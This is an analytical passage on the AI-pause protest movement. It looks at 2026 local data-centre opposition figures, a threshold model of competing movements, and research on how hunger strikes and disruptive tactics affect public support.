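Local fights over data centers were common by 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly as many as in all of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in those three months. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives figures for the second quarter, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives an estimate for the third.

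| Period in 2026 | Projects | Planned investment | What the figure covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | at least 75 | about $130 billion | Blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch |
| April–June | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed | TechSpot |
| July–September | not given | $64 billion | Halted | McLaren |

The decline may not be real. If the last figure leaves out projects that were delayed, opposition could have become more effective while the total fell. The totals also mix permanent defeats with postponements, and a developer turned away by one town may build in the next. Some projects fail for reasons other than opposition. The Contentious Politics of AI Network notes that Blue Owl Capital could not raise the money for a $4 billion data centre in Pennsylvania.

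Councils give way because local data centres are unpopular. In the Annenberg survey of February and March, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026) reports a later figure ten points higher, although a difference in the questions could explain part of the gap.

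Local politicians have lost their seats over data centres. Voters in Independence, Missouri, recalled a councilman who had approved one, with 68% in favour (Common Dreams, *Voters in Missouri City Overwhelmingly Vote to Recall Councilman*, 2026). In Festus, Missouri, four new members replaced incumbents on the council (Sewell and Quinn, *Where legislatures lag, local officials are stopping data centers altogether*, 2026). Opposition in Missouri and neighbouring Kansas spans the political spectrum (Edgell, *Data center backlash unites some Missouri and Kansas towns against lawmakers*, 2026).

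### Do local wins help a national campaign?

Local campaigns have begun to affect state law. Legislators from both parties proposed statewide moratoriums on data centres in 14 states in early 2026, and Maine's came within one House vote of passing. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) links to New York's announcement of the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centres. It also describes governments restricting data centres before any have been proposed, so the issue no longer depends on a particular building.

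The 833 groups would be valuable recruits. If each sent 20 people to a national march, about 16,700 would attend, many times more than at any pause protest so far. They already know each other and have experience pressuring politicians.

But many of them could be satisfied with much less than a pause. A resident of Peculiar who worried about the view got everything they wanted in October 2024, without any halt to AI development. Anthropic promised to cover the extra energy costs that its data centres create, and most of the big technology companies later signed a similar pledge. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning local data centres was lower when safeguards were offered.

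A temporary moratorium keeps campaigners busy while officials write rules, but those rules may then settle the matter. Researchers could find out whether campaigners more often continue or stop by following members of groups that won and groups that lost, and recording how many joined another AI campaign within a year, but nobody seems to have done this.

Companies usually need permission to build data centres, which gives opponents the kind of veto that helped Europe's GM campaigners. Marches on AI labs don't give the pause movement that power. But blocking construction is a crude way to get a pause, because it would also restrict ordinary computing, and companies could build in friendlier states or abroad.

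### A model of rival movements

*Competitive Social Mobilization in Threshold Models of Collective Action* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2026) examines when many small groups give way to one large movement. In the paper's model, N people start alone and several groups can grow at once, whereas Granovetter's model has a single crowd that people either join or don't.

A person's threshold T now refers to the size of one group, and the share of people with thresholds of k or less is

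P(T ≤ k) = (k/N)^γ.

If γ is 1, thresholds are spread evenly from 1 to N. The smaller γ is, the more people have low thresholds. In a population of 10,000, about 316 people would join a group of ten if γ is 0.5, ten would if γ is 1, and probably nobody would if γ is 2.

At each step the model picks a person at random. If that person is still alone, they consider a randomly chosen group, which may be just one other person, and join if it is big enough to meet their threshold. People never leave a group once they join. The middle three rows below assume fixed thresholds and come from a formula that Ishikawa and Fontanari fitted to simulations of 64,000 people.

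| γ | Share of people in the largest group |
|---|---|
| 0 | close to zero |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 99.7% |
| 1 or more | close to zero in a very large population |

When γ is 0, everyone will join anyone. People pair off with whoever they meet first, which uses up the recruits a large movement would need. Half of the final groups are pairs, and most of the rest have three or four members. As γ rises, people become choosier and the largest group gets bigger. But when γ reaches about 1, too few people are willing to start a group, and nearly everyone stays alone.

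The result is different if people draw a new threshold each time they consider joining a group. The chance that someone accepts a group is proportional to its size raised to the power γ, so with a γ of 2, a group ten times as large is a hundred times as likely to be accepted by someone who considers it. The critical value of γ is about 1.5. Below it, people end up scattered among many small groups, and above it a single group eventually absorbs nearly everyone. That group takes over slowly, though, and the fitted formula for a γ of 2 puts only about 69% of a population of one million in the largest group.

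Ishikawa and Fontanari suggest that when people are changeable, a government could prevent a mass movement by making small movements easier to join. They tested this only in simulations.

Some of the assumptions fit AI protest. People have few free Saturdays, so groups compete for them, and thresholds could be either fixed or changeable. Ishikawa and Fontanari think fixed thresholds are generally more realistic, but suggest that people's willingness to join something online may change from one post to the next. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK in September but mostly stayed at home in November, so their thresholds seem more changeable than fixed.

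Other assumptions in the model don't match the AI movement well. The model assumes that each person belongs to one group and stays in it, but someone can belong to both PauseAI and Pull the Plug, and can leave either. Groups in the model differ only in size, whereas Sloan chose a march because of its demand. The model also makes a lone person as likely to come across a tiny group as a huge one, although large groups get more publicity. Most importantly, groups in the model can't form alliances, but PauseAI and Pull the Plug formed one in February.

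The data-centre groups closely resemble the model's small groups, because a few neighbours can start one. But they have won despite being small, because each has to persuade only one council. Fragmentation is a much bigger problem for a movement that needs a treaty.

### Hunger strikes and blockades

Coalition partners also have to agree on tactics. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Members of the group Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI's office. No published experiment seems to have tested how the public reacts to these tactics, so the evidence comes from other movements.

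Disruption usually makes a group less popular. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which people read about protesters for causes such as animal rights. Those who read about extreme actions, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property, supported the movement less in all six and its cause less in five.

A movement's radicals can nevertheless help its moderates. In two experiments, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) described a moderate group to nearly 2,800 people, varying whether it had a radical counterpart. People supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

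Something similar may have happened in Britain in November 2022, when Just Stop Oil, a group campaigning against new oil and gas projects, disrupted London's M25 motorway for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) used surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. A United Nations climate summit was under way at the same time and may have caused some of the increase.

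The public doesn't always tell groups apart, especially after violence. In May 2016, riots broke out in Barcelona over the eviction of a squat while a survey was under way. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) compared answers from before and after the riots, and found that support for the 15-M movement, which grew out of Spain's protests of May 2011, fell by 12 percentage points. The drop came among weaker sympathisers rather than core supporters.

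Violence can also lose votes. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and early 1970s and found that counties near nonviolent protests moved 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points towards the Democrats in presidential elections. Using rainfall, as the Tea Party study did, Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 points towards the Republicans.

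A hunger strike should provoke less hostility than a motorway blockade because it harms only the striker. The sacrifice may also make the warning more believable. Blocking an AI company's door falls somewhere in between, since it inconveniences the company's staff but not thousands of commuters.

Even a successful radical wing would add few marchers directly. If hunger strikes raised British support for a halt by the same 2.6 points, about 1.4 million more adults would support one. In November, roughly one person marched for every 11,600 estimated to prefer a halt. At that ratio, the added support would bring out about 120 more marchers. Hunger strikes might do more by introducing a demand that others take up. Trazzi asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other labs did too. Six months later, Stop the AI Race marched through San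 Francisco to demand much the same pledge.
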